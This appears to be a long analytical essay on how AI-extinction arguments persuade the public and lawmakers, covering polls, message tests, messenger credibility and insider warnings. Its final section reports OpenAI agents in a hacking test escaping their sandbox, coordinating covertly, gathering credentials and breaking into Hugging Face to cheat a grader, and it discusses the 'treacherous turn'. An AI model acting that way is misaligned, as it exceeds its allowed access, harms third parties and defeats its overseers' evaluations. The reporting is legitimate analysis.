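People who chose to attend a lecture on a book with that title were already more interested than most, and they arrived thinking the odds were about even. The median answer was 5% when a 2023 survey asked AI researchers a similar question that didn't assume development would go unimpeded. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched group agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll. That left little room for agreement to grow, though strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. The matched results leave out about half of the audience, and there was no comparison group. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt some pressure to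 report more worry after hearing a worried speaker, pressure that anonymity reduces but doesn't remove.

### Why an hour may do more than a paragraph

The share of people who didn't change their answers was similar in the two studies, at 65% for AI Impacts and 61% at Harvard. Of those who did, 57% went up after the AI Impacts paragraph and 83% went up after the Harvard event. The comparison is rough because answering in ranges hides small changes. The hour-long event doesn't seem to have changed many more people's answers than the paragraph did, but the changes were more consistently upward.

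Inferential distance would explain some of this. A paragraph has room for about one step of the argument. In an hour, a speaker can explain how companies train AI, why its goals might come out wrong and why it might hide them, and listeners who get lost can ask questions. The treatment of objections differed too. People's estimates fell after AI Impacts printed counterarguments with no replies, and rose after Kestin raised counterarguments in front of a speaker who could answer them. A reader of the AI Impacts post proposed testing whether replies matter by adding one under each counterargument.

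Persuasion may also depend on whether people choose to listen. In a field experiment, eight weeks of covert persuasion by AI did little to change people's political views (Velez, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). Covert persuasion by a machine is very different from a lecture on AI risk, so the comparison is loose. Velez also warns that experiments with open persuasion can overstate its effect in real life, where people can avoid the conversation. That warning may apply to Harvard, where everyone had chosen to have the conversation.

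It is also possible that length made no difference. The two studies used different audiences, questions and answer formats, and two years of AI progress separated them. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people from one pool to the one-paragraph or the hour-long treatment.

An experiment at New York University falls between the two in length. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major societal harms from AI. Sessions in the study, including the surveys, took 38 minutes on average. Hou and colleagues report the results as Bayes factors, which are ratios:

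Bayes factor = how probable the data are if the reading changed opinions ÷ how probable they are if it did not

A factor near 1 means the data fit both hypotheses about equally well. Readers became more negative about AI's effect on society, with a factor of about 147,000, and less confident that testing can make AI safe, with a factor of 37. The result for agreement that humans may lose control of AI was inconclusive.

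The articles made people gloomier about AI in general but didn't clearly strengthen the belief most important to a takeover argument. Confidence in testing also fell, which matters because the treacherous turn depends on tests being unreliable. But some of that fall might come from the questions themselves, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order. They did the same with loss of control, which may have hidden a real effect there.

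The experiment mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people believe. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI in one of two styles. Some read that nobody fully understands how AI models "think", and others that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. The style made little or no difference. Advocates probably don't need to worry about whether to say that an AI "wants" something and can focus on the content instead.

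AI Impacts, Wilson, Hou and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares all measured opinions in the same session as the reading or talk. García Martínez warns that people can find a dense argument persuasive and soon forget it, and that warning would apply to all these results.

### Jobs first, extinction last

Changing someone's estimate by a few points may not make them act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) therefore asked about action, to learn which messages would mobilise people. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risks.

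A survey on 20 and 21 October 2025 asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and had to pick the one most likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative, and the one least likely to. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times across the survey. Forcing a choice prevents people from calling everything important, which they tend to do when rating items one by one.

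Jobs was the most persuasive theme, followed by children. The three messages about children did about equally well, which suggests that the theme works however it is worded. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, with the most support from Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People more often chose inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk scored lowest of all. The paper's abstract slightly overstates its results by calling existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics". It was worst or second worst for most groups, but came fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

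These scores are relative, so a low score doesn't mean that a message fails. If 1,000 people would sign a petition about any of the six themes, but all felt most strongly about jobs and least strongly about extinction, extinction would finish last in the test even though its petition would get 1,000 signatures. The scores are useful for choosing which message to lead with when there is only room for one.

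The test also recorded what people said would move them, but didn't measure whether it did. In Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. So a theme can rank first and still prompt few letters to Congress. Since the respondents were members of the public, the ranking also doesn't show which theme would work on a senator, who hears from chip companies and defence officials as well as worried parents.

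None of the six themes was specifically about a sudden takeover. Existential risk covers both slow and fast routes to extinction, so the test can't show whether suddenness helped or hurt the theme.

### Why extinction may have come last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the result, all taken from research on other subjects. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI, and none of the three fully fits their own results.

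One proposed explanation for extinction's poor score is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of mortality makes people defensive, so they dismiss the message and hold more tightly to what they already believed. But then other themes that involve death should also have scored poorly, and weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. The theme of children did very well, even though focus group participants kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides the press had connected with chatbots.

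Another suggestion is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that starts at 1 and doubles every six months will reach 1,024 after five years. Someone who sees it grow from 1 to 2 in the first six months, and expects it to keep adding 1 every six months, will predict 11. This bias is well documented, and it probably makes a very rapid rise in AI's abilities harder to believe. It is a less convincing explanation for this test's result, because people can understand a short message about extinction without working out growth rates. Speed was also one of the better arguments in the AI Impacts poll.

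The third suggestion is that people engage with things they can connect to their own lives. This fits the top of the table well, since most people have a job or know a child. It fits the rest less well. Mental health and inequality are part of many people's lives and did badly, while hardly anyone has personal experience of a weapon of mass destruction. (One unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the score for mental health. Without it the theme would have averaged about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst almost equally often.)

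A simpler explanation is that people think extinction is unlikely. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) asked people to rate different outcomes of AI. Participants thought existential risks would be about as serious as immediate ones if they happened, but rated them as less likely and thought AI was less capable of causing them. Most people put more effort into preventing a likely harm than a similarly serious but unlikely one, even if they aren't in denial about death.

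If that is the main reason, belief and motivation are closely connected. Someone who left the Harvard lecture thinking that catastrophe was more likely than not might rank the 18 messages differently from the average American. Advocates could then lead with extinction when they have an hour, but would do better with jobs when they have only a sentence. Nobody has yet given people the long argument and then the forced-choice test.

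People may also doubt that a petition could do anything about extinction. García Martínez heard similar despair from parliamentarians. A law that stops a superintelligence is harder to imagine than one that keeps children off a chatbot.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should start with jobs and children, then use the resulting pressure to push for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks, such as safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability. They admit that the effort could get no further than something like age limits for chatbots. Even if it succeeded, rules that rely on testing would do less against a sudden takeover than against most other dangers from AI, because an AI could behave well during tests and turn on people only once it was powerful enough to succeed (the "treacherous turn").

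### Whether extinction stories crowd out present harms

Critics of the sudden-takeover argument often say it distracts people from harm AI is already doing. If they are right, advocates do damage even when they persuade nobody. Haven's advice to the Senate, to start with harms to Americans today, comes from the same concern about distraction.

Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants. All the participants in the first and third experiments were American, and half of those in the second were British. Some participants read five news headlines with opening lines about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing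 various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

Reading a few existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The effect is modest, and the evidence for it was weaker on a ten-point scale, but the study was much larger and more careful than the AI Impacts poll.

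Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where readers thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. That result fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it didn't reappear in the third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi needed the correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold, 69 tests of nonexistent effects would produce three or four false positives.

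So people seem able to worry about both. In a University of Zurich statement about the study, Gilardi said that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" In its review of the research, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' time. Attention is scarcer in government, where a legislative committee has a fixed number of hearings and a research agency has a fixed budget.

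The evidence about institutions is mostly argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out what critics would need to show to claim that talk of extinction causes hype and investment in AI, which in turn distracts from present harms. They would need to show that hype has increased, that the talk caused the increase, and that the increase caused the distraction. The paper proposes a simpler explanation for the increase, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and worry about extinction followed. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that time senators spend on doomsday scenarios leaves them less time for problems such as biased hiring software.

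### What Americans told pollsters in late 2026

Headline polls from autumn 2026 show widespread concern about AI, but they may overstate how far advocates have succeeded. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September after a series of warnings about rogue AI agents, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat). Two weeks earlier, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk.

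"Concerned" is a low bar, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can honestly say they are somewhat concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and finds that the answer options matter too. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, while 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, so the wording affects the exact percentages but not the general mood.

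That mood is also partly specific to the United States. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. An advocate briefing ministers abroad shouldn't assume that voters there feel the way Quinnipiac's respondents do.

In another Quinnipiac question, closer to the sudden-takeover argument, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. This agrees with the AI Impacts poll, where arguments about people and their tools did better than arguments about hostile new agents. The two polls used very different methods, so their agreement makes the finding more credible. But a third is still a large minority for an idea that most people knew only from films a few years ago.

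Americans wanted to slow AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll, 47% said AI companies should slow down and 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it.

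People can hold these views without believing in takeover. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and people who distrust a company usually want somebody else to check its products. Advocates therefore claim too much when they quote the 86% as support for the sudden-takeover argument.

Concern has also become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, after three years of warnings, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. President Trump's opposition to slowing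 AI down may have contributed to this divide, since many voters take cues from their party's leaders, but these polls can't show that it did.

The partisan divide nearly disappears when the question is about control. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, with similar shares of Democrats and Republicans. Protecting workers scored about the same, whereas in the Seismic test jobs easily beat existential risk. Perhaps "human control" appeals to people whom "extinction" puts off. Or perhaps people call everything important when they can, which is why Trippenbach and colleagues forced them to choose. Adding "human control" to their test as a seventh theme would help show which explanation is right.

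### Concern and salience

All these questions were about AI, so the answers don't show how much AI matters to people compared with other issues. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose biggest worry about AI was losing work to self-driving trucks. A politician couldn't tell from this whether AI would affect Theusch's vote.

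Older surveys show that people can be concerned about AI without thinking about it much. Wilson cites a 2023 survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, in which 22% of American adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years, yet fewer than 10% worried a lot about AI in everyday life. Wilson thinks that at least 22% ought to be worrying a lot. But people also know that they will die one day, and most don't think about it much. In the same survey, 42% chose nuclear war as the most likely of several threats to cause human extinction, and 4% chose AI.

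In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation asked more directly how important people consider AI, surveying about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Yet when the same research asked about AI specifically, 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues put concern about losing control of AI at around 60% across various polls, similar to the figure for jobs.

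Those rankings predate the warnings of September 2026, and AI may well have risen since. Even if it has, voters may not reward politicians for acting on it. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. A voter who fears AI but sees no difference between the candidates on AI has no reason to change their vote. The most useful poll for a legislator would ask people to name the country's most important problem without mentioning AI first, then ask those who named AI which candidate they would switch to because of it.

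## How much the messenger matters

Few voters or legislators can check whether an AI might hide its goals. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) tested Americans' knowledge of AI, just under half could accurately assess its ability to deceive humans, and fewer its ability to avoid being shut down. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, decided which answers were accurate. People who can't evaluate an argument have to decide whether to trust the person making it, as most patients do with a diagnosis.

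### What a warning is worth

The rule for how far to move is the same one that applies to a passed safety test:

odds of danger afterwards = odds of danger before × P(this person warns if the danger is real) ÷ P(this person warns if it is not)

A warning is worth listening to only if the speaker would be less likely to give it if the danger weren't real. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 19. A warning the speaker is twice as likely to give if the danger is real raises the odds to 2 to 19, or about 10%, and one the speaker is eight times as likely to give raises them to 8 to 19, or about 30%.

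The figures below are invented, but they show how the rule treats different speakers.

| Who warns | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Ratio | A 5% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid advocate | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 5% |
| Head of an AI company | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 6% |
| Independent scientist | 40% | 20% | 2 | 10% |
| Insider who gives up money to speak | 8% | 1% | 8 | 30% |

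The insider in this table would probably stay silent even if the danger were real, but a warning from the insider is still the strongest evidence of danger. The advocate's warning is almost no evidence because giving warnings is the advocate's job. An advocate can still offer a good argument, but the listener has to be able to follow the reasoning.

Warnings from the heads of AI companies are harder to judge. Critics quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) suspect that AI companies exaggerate their products' power to raise their valuations and to invite rules that would favour the companies already in the lead. If so, they would give warnings whether or not the danger was real. But talk of extinction could also frighten customers or bring in rules the companies don't want, which would make a warning more credible. Many listeners distrust the companies and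 will probably assume the worse motive. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, only 15% trusted AI companies to make the right decisions about the technology, as The Decoder reported.

Independent scientists have less to gain, but it's easy to give their combined warnings too much weight. If ten scientists each gave a warning with a ratio of 2, and their judgements were independent, the legislator's 5% would become 98%. But scientists read the same papers and talk to each other, so their judgements aren't independent. They also disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. Advocates can say that the unconcerned haven't studied the problem, but a sceptic can answer that people study AI safety because they are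 already worried. A senator who wants a reassuring expert can find one, as the Senate did when it invited Andrew Ng.

An insider who gives up money to warn the public is unlikely to be lying for money. That is good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong, and a large laboratory is likely to employ somebody who is. Suppose it has 1,000 researchers, each with a 1 in 500 chance of resigning with a public warning if the danger isn't real and an 8 in 500 chance if it is. The chance that at least one of them resigns is then about 86% if the danger isn't real and almost 100% if it is. At least one resignation is therefore less than 1.2 times as likely when the danger is real, even though any particular researcher is 8 times as likely to resign. The number of resignations is much more informative, since the expected number is about two if the danger isn't real and 16 if it is.

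### ControlAI's list of names

García Martínez describes what happens when an advocate opens a meeting with a parliamentarian by saying that AI poses an extinction risk. The parliamentarian will probably ask "How so?", and the advocate then has to prove the claim. A policy adviser from a campaign group lacks the standing to do that convincingly.

The adviser García Martínez prefers to begin by handing parliamentarians the list of people who signed the 2023 extinction statement, explaining who Hinton and Bengio are and pointing out the company heads. Sometimes a parliamentarian remarks, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." Some are surprised or uncomfortable that people who build AI signed. García Martínez tells them about having had the same reaction and wondering what was behind the concern, then moves on to how companies develop AI.

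The visitor still has to make the argument, but the names lead the listener to ask why these people are worried rather than whether the visitor is a crank, and that leaves most of a 45-minute meeting for the answer. Advocates had used famous names long before this. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) repeats earlier advice to cite people such as Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and Bill Gates when introducing general audiences to the subject. Russell is an AI researcher, but Hawking was a physicist and Gates built a software company, so the advice relied on fame as well as expertise. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, assures readers that the scientists giving the warning are "neither outsiders nor doom mongers".

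ControlAI also cites authorities who are closer to the listener. García Martínez quotes Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, who said in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". A backbencher from the same party can repeat that without sounding eccentric. Parliamentarians also like recent newspaper articles and often ask to keep them.

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which parliamentarians sign, opens by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have called for action on extinction risk. It mentions extinction nowhere else. Its own claims are that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security and that Britain should regulate the most powerful AI. If a journalist mocks a signatory for believing in killer robots, the signatory can truthfully answer that the line about extinction reports what the scientists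 have said. This wording makes the statement easier to sign, but it also makes a signature weaker evidence that the signatory personally fears extinction.

García Martínez recommends the list of names from experience and reports no trial comparing parliamentarians who heard only the claim with others who also heard the names. ControlAI holds enough meetings to run such a trial, and would only have to choose the opening of each meeting at random and count the signatures from each group.

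A commenter on García Martínez's post argued that if a small campaign can sway lawmakers this easily, industry lobbyists with something pleasant to offer should be able to sway them further. Another replied that parliamentarians would then have to be impressed by whoever reached them first. But technology firms do lobby many of the same lawmakers, and they also have famous people to speak for them.

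### Why authority does less for the public

In the AI Impacts poll, the argument from expert opinion did worst. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which executives' warnings were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives.

The most careful experiment on messengers concerns AI's environmental impact rather than the risk of takeover. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a message from a scientist or a journalist saying that AI was good or bad for the environment, or to read nothing. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100. The negative message lowered the rating by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. The positive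 message raised it by about 20 points with a scientist and 21 with a journalist. The messenger made a detectable difference to only one of many outcomes, the preference for a fridge with AI in it, and that result could easily be chance given the number of comparisons. Brodeur and colleagues also cite an earlier study of home heating, in which varying the messenger's knowledge and trustworthiness made no difference either.

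This is good evidence that a scientist's name adds little to a plausible message, but weaker evidence about the sudden-takeover argument. The journalists were reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientific authority, and neither source had an obvious motive to mislead. Most people also find it easy to believe that data centres use a lot of electricity, whereas a listener has more reason to ask who is speaking when a claim sounds absurd.

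AI scientists may also have less authority than other scientists. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, which draws on a panel of American adults from 2023 to 2025, reports that people viewed them less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they believed AI scientists' work was causing unintended consequences. This belief could weaken a warning from an AI scientist, but it could also strengthen it, because people who already think AI scientists are reckless may find it easy to believe one who admits to being reckless.

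Differences in audience and length may reconcile these results with ControlAI's experience. Parliamentarians rely on other people's expertise all day and are used to asking who supports a proposal, but participants in an online survey are not. The meetings are also much longer. In a one-paragraph message, any persuasion has to come from the name, whereas in a briefing the name only has to keep the listener interested until the explanation starts. The Harvard lecture that Kestin and Soares surveyed fits this account, since it moved mostly newcomers. But Soares had an hour and a book as well as a reputation, so we can't tell how much his reputation contributed.

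Politicians probably differ most from survey participants in needing to justify their position to others. A survey participant risks nothing by agreeing that AI is dangerous, but a politician who signs a statement may have to defend it. As García Martínez notes, "It was a compelling pitch from nice people" is not an adequate defense. A list of laureates is a better one. Authority could therefore change what politicians are willing to sign without changing what they believe, and an opinion survey would not detect that effect.

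Political allies can provide cover, as scientists can. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute boasted that AI was the only issue uniting Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders. The four had endorsed a declaration of priorities such as "Keeping Humans In Charge". They have so little else in common that it's hard to think of a shared motive for exaggerating. But none of them is an authority on whether AI could take over, and people can support the declaration without believing that AI could do so.

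### The Coxon and Hubinger warnings

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He accused both companies of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

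Coxon expected to be accused of hype and wrote that this was "not a marketing stunt". The timing of his departure supported that. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he explained that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still held shares in OpenAI, but calling a company irresponsible is unlikely to raise its share price. Giving up the Anthropic shares doesn't rule out that he wanted attention or was honestly mistaken.

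Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, and that he worried about what the pressure to race would do later. He could, however, report first-hand that senior people who sound measured in the press "express fear privately". An insider's word is valuable on that point because outsiders cannot check it, but it is much less valuable on whether the fear is justified.

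Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Common Dreams also quoted his view that "the risk from present models is low". Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

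Hubinger kept his job and gave up no shares, so his warning lacked the sacrifice that made Coxon's credible. His was credible because, as head of alignment science, he admitted that his company has no plan for preventing its product from ending the world. A company that wants to look powerful might like the public to hear about that danger, but it gains nothing from such an admission. The company also has only one person in that post, so he wasn't just the one researcher in a thousand who volunteered a warning. But people who choose to work on alignment usually worry about AI already, so anyone in his post might well give a similar figure even if AI were safe.

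People disagreed about how to interpret the warnings. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Hubinger's post was widely taken for either a terrible gaffe or calculated fear marketing, weeks before a stock market flotation that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* treated it as the first honest account from someone senior. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Goedecke collected the ways readers explained the warnings away. Some suspected a campaign for regulation, self-promotion or an attempt to lift share prices. Others thought that anyone who really believed the warnings would be bombing data centres instead of posting. Goedecke answers that AI researchers have been writing about the danger since the mid-2000s, long before there were any shares to promote.

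The 10% figure also took on a different meaning outside AI research. Axios observes that researchers may use such a number as shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while other people compare it with the risk they would accept from an aeroplane. The aeroplane comparison seems fair to me as a test of whether to proceed, but it doesn't help establish whether 10% is right.

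Some critics accepted that the insiders were sincere but disputed their claims. The computer scientist Cal Newport replied that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. The complaint in Fortune (2026) was more practical: "So what do we do about it?"

### Reach is a poor measure of credibility

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares it with earlier warnings from people at least as senior. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about a million in two days. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Coxon's warning still went furthest, which suggests that the messenger's standing does not determine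 how far a warning travels.

Lichtenberg attributes this mostly to timing. By September 2026 Americans had turned against data centres, with at least 71% opposing one nearby in two polls, so they were receptive to an attack on AI companies. Hubinger's support also helped. Lichtenberg also describes an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for what happens when a claim, true or false, comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it.

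A legislator should therefore be careful about treating those views as evidence. If a million people repeat Coxon's warning because they saw it trending, they add nothing to what Coxon and Hubinger know. Some of those people vote, however, so a politician may still have an excellent reason to pay attention to them.

### When an extreme prediction discredits the speaker

Dozens of members of Congress called for action after the warnings, and some proposed bills. But *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes an anonymous senior House Democrat, the party's leading member on a committee, who said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The lawmaker added that people who make "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker did agree that Congress needed to understand AI better, and supported a special committee, partly to spare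 their own staff the work of learning about it.

It can be rational for an official to leave a meeting slightly more worried about an AI takeover but much less inclined to invite the visitor back. Suppose the official puts the danger at 5% and thinks the visitor is equally likely to be careful or an alarmist. Alarmists predict catastrophe 80% of the time, whether or not the danger is real. Careful people predict it 80% of the time if the danger is real, but only 2% of the time if it isn't. After hearing the visitor predict catastrophe, the official should raise the chance of danger from 5% to about 9% and lower the chance that the visitor is careful from 50% to about 7%.

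The speaker's reputation greatly changes the result. If the official had been 95% sure that the speaker was careful, the same prediction would raise the official's estimate of the chance of danger to about 42%, and the official would still think the speaker was probably careful. The model is simplified and its numbers are invented, but it gives ControlAI a reason to show sceptical officials a laureate's signature before making any claim of its own. It also suggests that an unknown advocate should begin with claims the official can check.

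Putting a date on a prediction also risks discrediting other people's later warnings if the prediction fails. When Coxon's post appeared, Newport recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Coxon had nothing to do with that forecast, but its failure made another former employee's warning easier to dismiss.

How much a failed forecast should count depends on how confident it was. If one person gives a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years, another gives 90%, and no catastrophe happens, both views should lose ground to a view that put the chance near zero. The odds that the first person's view was right, relative to that view, should fall by only a tenth, while the odds for the second person's should fall by nine-tenths. But listeners tend to remember the date and forget the probability, which hurts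 cautious forecasters. Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, and by 2031 many people may remember that he said it would.

Leaving out the date makes a warning less urgent. Forecasting extinction is also an unusually bad way to build a reputation, since nobody would be left to give credit for a correct forecast. Forecasters can earn credit by predicting earlier steps, such as when AI will do most AI research without human help, or whether larger language models will stall as Newport expects. A legislator could ask Coxon and Newport to write down what they expect AI to be able to do by the end of 2027, and then check who was right.

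## Real incidents, demonstrations and fiction

In July 2026, two months before Coxon's resignation, AI models at OpenAI got out of a test environment and broke into another company's computers. Both companies confirmed it, so nobody had to take an insider's word for it. People who hear that an AI might escape its makers' control have to imagine it happening and judge whether that is realistic. Once it has happened, they only have to decide whether it was an ordinary lapse in computer security or an early case of what MIRI warns about.

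How far an incident should move someone depends on which step of the argument they doubted. A legislator who gives each of six independent steps an 80% chance should give the conclusion 26%. If an incident establishes one of those steps, that engineers can't reliably set an AI's goals, the legislator's estimate should rise only to 33%. A colleague who had given that step 20% and the other five 80% should go from 7% to 33%. Another colleague, who had given 20% to the step about speed and 80% to the rest, should go from 7% to 8%.

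### What happened at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 16 July it disclosed a break-in by an AI agent, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. The fullest account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in late August.

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, without some of its usual safeguards, to see the most they could do. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks may have had no solution. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up. They exploited unknown security flaws, reached the internet, traded tips on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems, and broke into Hugging Face because the answers might be there.

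They were cheating in an exam. Most already had the answer they needed, but carried on because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had got it.

This incident is good evidence for the step about goals. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill, but its training had produced agents that pursued a high score in ways nobody had asked for. The incident also gives some support to the claim that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, since some agents dropped their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group.

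The incident gives much less support to the claim that a dangerous AI would hide its intentions. The agents described what they were doing in their written reasoning, and sometimes added that it was probably unauthorised. OpenAI found that its current system for monitoring that reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on this test. Some agents read the message board and refused to join in. OpenAI also found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. Nothing in the account involves AI improving itself, so someone who doubted that AI's abilities would rise rapidly has no new reason to believe it.

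The Hugging Face break-in wasn't very sudden either, as OpenAI had about six weeks of warning and didn't use it. An agent left the first message on 12 May, and another reached the internet on 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed this sort of behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage in early July didn't know how much it mattered. Their staff rebuilt the affected system and the tests resumed. Agents got into Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July.

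Most of these details come from OpenAI, which was explaining its own failure and had an interest in showing that its safeguards would have worked. But it let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the models' behaviour and publish their own report.

News headlines framed the incident differently. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) suggests an accident, while *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) suggests something closer to a revolt. Each is partly right, since OpenAI never intended an attack on Hugging Face, but the agents broke in deliberately to get answers. Readers who remember "by mistake" will probably want better security, while those who remember "went rogue" may want fewer such models.

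### A message test on both sides of the news

Engagious, a research firm, happened to be testing messages about AI risk that summer. It held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July, then ran a second round on 13 and 20 August. These were dial tests, in which people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. The message that Engagious ended up recommending has four stages:

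1. Current problems, namely jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. Emerging problems, with the Hugging Face incident as the example.
3. Future problems, starting with people who use AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and ending with AI that threatens humans by itself.
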